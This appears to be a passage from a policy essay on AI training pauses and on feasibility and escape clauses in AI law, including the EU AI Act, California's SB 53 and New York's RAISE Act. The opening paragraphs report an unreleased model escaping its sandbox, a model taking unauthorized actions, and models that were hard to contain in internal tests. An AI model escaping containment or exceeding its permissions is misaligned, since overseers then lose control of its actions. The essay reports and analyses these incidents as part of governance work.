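OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, though not because a model had reached a published threshold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI stopped its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment about half a year earlier.

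By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described unreleased models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, so its 2025 framework may no longer be a complete guide to its rules.

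On November 30 both companies went further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on the news. One day's trading is poor evidence about the cost of a pause, but it does not support the idea that investors will always punish one.

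Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* describes an essay that OpenAI published the same day. In it, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It also proposed extending the original if-then rule to all developers, who would have to show adequate safeguards before their systems pass each new capability threshold.

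Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The November training delay is a partial test at best, since it lasts six weeks and Amodei presented it as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. It ends on schedule whether or not the safeguards work, whereas a pause commitment would have lasted until they did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes safe AI is possible, or how he would find out that it was not.

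An agreement among companies could remove the need for competitor exits. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, though rivals might be hard to persuade. In June, Anthropic had asked for a way to slow or pause development that would let companies verify one another's compliance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

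*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI paper, sets out how this could work. When one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company pauses the related work and the others are told to do the same. The companies analyze the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. A rival's dangerous model is therefore a reason for everyone to stop, whereas a competitor exit treats it as a reason to continue. In its simplest version the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so a company that refused to join could still give the others a reason to leave.

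Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Training of its next model is due to begin the same month.

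## Writing feasibility clauses into AI law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide when to relax their own safety rules. A legislature that writes such rules has to decide in advance who may relax them, and on what evidence. The European Union had to do this in a hurry, because the start date of its main AI rules was approaching and the documents that tell companies how to comply were unfinished.

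### Rules without standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places heavy duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first, listed in Annex III, includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI for policing and border control. The duties for this group were due to start on August 2, 2026. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The duties for that group were due to start a year later.

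Companies that sell these systems must control risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight. The duties are broad, so the EU asked its standards bodies to write detailed technical standards. A company that follows the official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying unless someone shows otherwise. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and so were many of the national authorities and testing bodies that would check the systems.

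This was not technical infeasibility in the strict sense, because a company could test its hiring software for bias without a standard. But it could not be sure that regulators would accept the test. The delay also came from standards bodies, the Commission and national governments, while the duty fell on companies.

### A start date that depended on readiness

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the missing documents. Under the wording in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table of the competing drafts, the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems 12 months after it. If the Commission made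 no decision, they would apply to Annex III systems on December 2, 2027 and to Annex I systems on August 2, 2028. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the proposal was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

These backstop dates limited the delay to 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, and the Commission's decision could only shorten it. A decision on February 1, 2027 would have started the Annex III rules on August 1, four months before the backstop. A decision after June 2, 2027 would not have affected the Annex III rules, because the backstop would have passed before the six months were up.

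The proposal would also have given companies relief for as long as the Commission did nothing, up to the backstop. This reversed the default in section 55.7, the offshore air rule.

The trigger was vague too. It was the Commission's decision, not the availability of standards, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out. The Commission could therefore have called guidelines "adequate" before any standard appeared, or delayed its decision after the standards were finished. Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) found "no clear test for adequacy".

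### Why the conditional start did not survive

Business groups agreed on a delay but not on its form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. The German industry federation BDI and CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, wanted fixed dates. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), CCIA Europe called the Commission's mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and said that six months' notice was too short.

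Denmark and Ireland also backed fixed dates, in national comments from February collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The Council and two parliamentary committees adopted fixed dates in March, the committees by 101 votes to 9. Their reason was "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

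The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore makes the start dates for the high-risk rules fixed rather than conditional. The rules now begin on December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible start dates, so every company gets the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Parliament passed the regulation in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

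Fixed dates let companies plan their testing and budgets. They also stop anyone from gaining time by delaying the standards, which the telecommunications groups' version would have allowed because it had no backstop. But the regulation has no provision for what happens if the standards are late again. In the explanatory recitals, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have support ready "in due time". Denmark had asked for guidance at least six months before the rules apply. The regulation sets a firm date, August 1, 2027, for guidance on combining the AI Act with product-safety laws, but none for the standards.

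Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. Some may plan on one anyway, because the Omnibus took effect on July 27, only six days before the original deadline. As in the earlier worked example, a company that thinks relief is likely has less reason to prepare.

The delay will permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk duties cover a system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 and never significantly changes its design can keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk rules. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from launch. Public authorities' systems must still comply by August 2, 2030. A drafter who postpones a duty for new products should check whether an existing clause for products already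 on the market turns the postponement into an exemption.

Critics faulted the delay both for going too far and for doing too little. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the original timetable, or at least to make the delay as short as possible. They feared harm to fundamental rights and legal certainty, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026). The consumer organization BEUC and several civil society groups also objected. CCIA Europe (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum". Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had only given itself more time.

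The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical, which made these arguments harder to settle. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. An impact assessment would normally also have considered the people whom the systems turn down for jobs or loans during the delay.

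### Marking AI-made content "as far as this is technically feasible"

Article 50(2) of the AI Act makes feasibility part of the duty. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". They may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

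The feasibility phrase limits how good the marking must be but does not remove the duty to mark. A company cannot skip marking on the grounds that watermarks are imperfect, but it can argue that a mark which disappears after heavy editing is the best anyone can do. Companies decide this for themselves, without applying to anyone, so no register will show how often they rely on the phrase.

Text is especially hard to mark reliably. One method makes a model slightly favor certain words, chosen by a secret key, so that a detector with the key can count them. Suppose that half the words in ordinary text are on the favored list by chance, and that marked text uses them 70% of the time. A marked passage of 100 words would contain about 70 favored words, a count that ordinary text reaches only about once in 25,000 passages. A marked passage of 25 words would contain about 18, but around 2% of ordinary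 passages of the same length have at least that many. The method can therefore be reliable for an essay but too unreliable to use on a short message. Rewriting the text also weakens the mark.

CCIA Europe asked for the duty to mark text to wait "until effective technical solutions exist", and for computer code to be exempt because altering it can break a program. Lawmakers did not adopt the first request, which set no latest start date. Instead, they gave systems on the market before August 2, 2026 a grace period that covered text, images and sound. The Commission had proposed six months and the parliamentary committees three, but the final regulation allowed four, until December 2, 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start.

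The Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and a voluntary code of practice on marking now exists, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, called for companies to combine techniques, such as information attached to a file and an invisible watermark in the content itself, on the grounds that no single technique currently meets all the requirements. Under this approach, a company could plead infeasibility only for what the combined techniques cannot do.

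That reading has limited legal force. According to the recitals of the European Union regulation, following such a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. A regulator could decide that a signatory should have done more, and a company that did not sign can defend a different view of what is feasible. Companies therefore cannot tell from the code what a court will accept.

### Changing or breaking a safety framework in California and New York

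California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes the safeguards it has chosen.

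Under the law, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. But a company that doesn't follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. False statements about compliance carry the same maximum penalty, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

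A company that expects to miss its own safeguard can therefore avoid a violation by amending its framework first, and it can use the loosened version for up to 30 days before publishing it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends heavily on embarrassment. The law also doesn't stop a company from writing a competitor exit into its framework, and a company that uses the exit as written still complies.

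The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law gives companies 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the March 2026 amendments, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states' laws face some legal risk, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

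Neither law needs an escape clause, because companies can rewrite their own duties. A law might need one if the legislature set the threshold and the safeguard itself, as New York's nearly did.

### A release ban that already applies

The EU now has a narrow release ban of this kind. Since December 2, 2026, companies have been banned from selling or launching AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Companies may still develop the technical capability. Fines for violating the AI Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

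According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company whose system still regularly produces such images despite using the best existing filter therefore has to keep it off the market. Under Article 50(2), by contrast, doing the best that is feasible is enough. The word "reasonable" gives companies some flexibility, for example developers of open-source models, who cannot monitor how people use them, but the ban has no procedure for excusing anyone.

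The same regulation also requires the Commission to identify, by August 2, 2027, cases in which product-safety laws already protect people at least as well as a requirement in the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the requirement for those products, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

### An illustrative clause

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that can give significant help with making biological weapons, unless it has a specified filter. The filter screens each request and answer, and in the official test it must let through no more than one dangerous request in 1,000. A developer then builds a model that writes DNA sequences instead of sentences, which the filter cannot assess. An escape clause for this law could read as follows.

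1. The Authority may permit the release of a named model without the filter if the developer proves that no existing method, whatever its cost, can make the filter pass the official test on that model. The developer must also prove that the measures in the permit will keep the risk of serious harm at or below the level that the filter would achieve.
2. The cost of the filter, a commercial deadline and the conduct of competitors are not grounds for a permit.
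3. The developer shall give the Authority and independent testers full access to the model and to all its test results, including failures. If the evidence is inconclusive, the Authority shall refuse.
4. The Authority shall decide within 90 days and may grant a permit only if a panel of experts with no financial interest in any developer agrees. If the Authority makes no decision, the ban continues.
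5. A permit allows use only by organizations that it names, through a service that the developer controls. It never allows the developer to publish or transfer the model's weights.
6. The developer shall verify each user, keep records of use, report any dangerous output within 24 hours, and carry out a published research plan for a filter that works on the model.
7. A permit lasts six months, and the Authority may renew it once on new evidence. It ends immediately if a filter passes the official test on a comparable model, or if the measures no longer meet the standard in paragraph 1.
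8. The Authority shall publish each permit and its reasons at least 14 days before release. It may withhold only details that would help someone cause the harm, and shall give those to a committee of the legislature.
9. Anyone may ask a court to review whether the evidence supports both findings in paragraph 1. Each year the Authority shall report how many models were above the threshold and how many permits it granted, renewed and ended. After three permits for the same reason, it shall propose a new official test.

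The trigger in paragraph 1 is narrower than most. It depends on whether a filter works today, so the Authority does not have to predict research, as EPA had to for the 1975 cars. A ban on release sets no deadline for the developer to succeed, and the developer can apply again when it has better evidence. The clause excludes competitors' conduct as a reason for relief, an exception that AI companies have written into their own policies. As a result, a careful developer may lose business to a careless one abroad, and this clause cannot solve that problem.

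Regulators should require proof that the filter is impossible, since nobody can be certain that the substitute is equally safe. The filter has a record and the substitute does not, so every substitution adds some risk, and a developer should not take that risk only to save money.

The amount of proof needed depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as it did with the 1975 cars. By the same formula, if a wrong grant does 999 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the Authority has to be 99.9% sure that the substitute protects as well as the filter. Tests can hardly establish that for a model open to everyone. If releasing the model only to 20 vetted laboratories cuts the ratio to 19, then 95% is enough. This lower requirement is the main reason for limiting relief to named users.

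Testing can verify the second figure. If a substitute blocks every dangerous request in about 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the trials resemble real attacks. Attackers look for the weakest point and try it repeatedly, so the clause gives independent testers access to the model instead of relying on the developer's own sample.

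A public authority takes time to decide, and 90 days is long in a fast-moving industry, but a developer can shorten the wait by applying before it finishes training. The panel's veto guards against an Authority under political pressure, though it also lets a few cautious experts block a useful model. A legislature that worries more about delay could make the panel advisory and require the Authority to publish its reasons when it overrules the panel.

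Paragraph 5 keeps the relief reversible. A developer can switch off a service but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an end date would have no effect on those copies. The six-month limit and single renewal are a judgement. A shorter period would hardly justify the work of applying, while a longer one would let users come to depend on a model that may have to go offline.

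Paragraph 6 includes a research plan because a developer with a permit already has some income from the model and so has less reason to make the filter work. Publishing the plan lets outsiders check whether the developer followed it. The 14 days before release give a challenger time to go to court before the permit can do any harm. The figure of three permits in paragraph 9 is arbitrary, but some figure is necessary because repeated permits for DNA models would show that the official test is wrong for them.

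### The case for having no clause

The best argument against any feasibility clause in AI law is that relief would permit the harm the law exists to prevent. When EPA gave carmakers an extra year, the air stayed dirtier for that year and then improved. But one wrongly permitted AI model could help someone start an epidemic, and no later reduction in harm elsewhere would make up for it.

An AI developer can always obey a release ban by not releasing the model, so the usual reason for an escape clause, that the rule may be impossible to obey, doesn't apply. Union Electric, a power company, by contrast, could not obey Missouri's limits without a working scrubber unless it shut down plants that supplied a city.

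Small risks also add up across permits. If each permit has a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 permits is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Applications would probably be most frequent for the most valuable models, where pressure on the Authority is greatest.

This clause waives a required method but keeps the required level of protection. Without it, the law would ban a DNA model even if other measures made it just as safe, and researchers would lose a tool that might help them develop vaccines. Lawmakers can also end up abandoning or delaying a strict rule for everyone at once. New York's legislature abolished its 2030 climate target, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules for all companies without examining any company's case. Permitting one model on the basis of published evidence would do less damage than either.

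The weak point in this reply is that a developer wanting to release a model without equal protection gains nothing from the clause, so it will still lobby the legislature to weaken the ban. The clause reduces pressure only from developers with a good substitute. The objection would be right if relief could lower the level of protection, even for six months.

A legislature can avoid much of the problem by stating the required result in the ban itself, such as no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 attempts, and letting developers choose the method. The law then needs no exception for the DNA model. But inspectors can check whether a named filter is running much more easily than they can measure whether an unfamiliar safeguard works. The EU's ban on intimate images specifies a result, so EU regulators will have to judge each company's safeguards.
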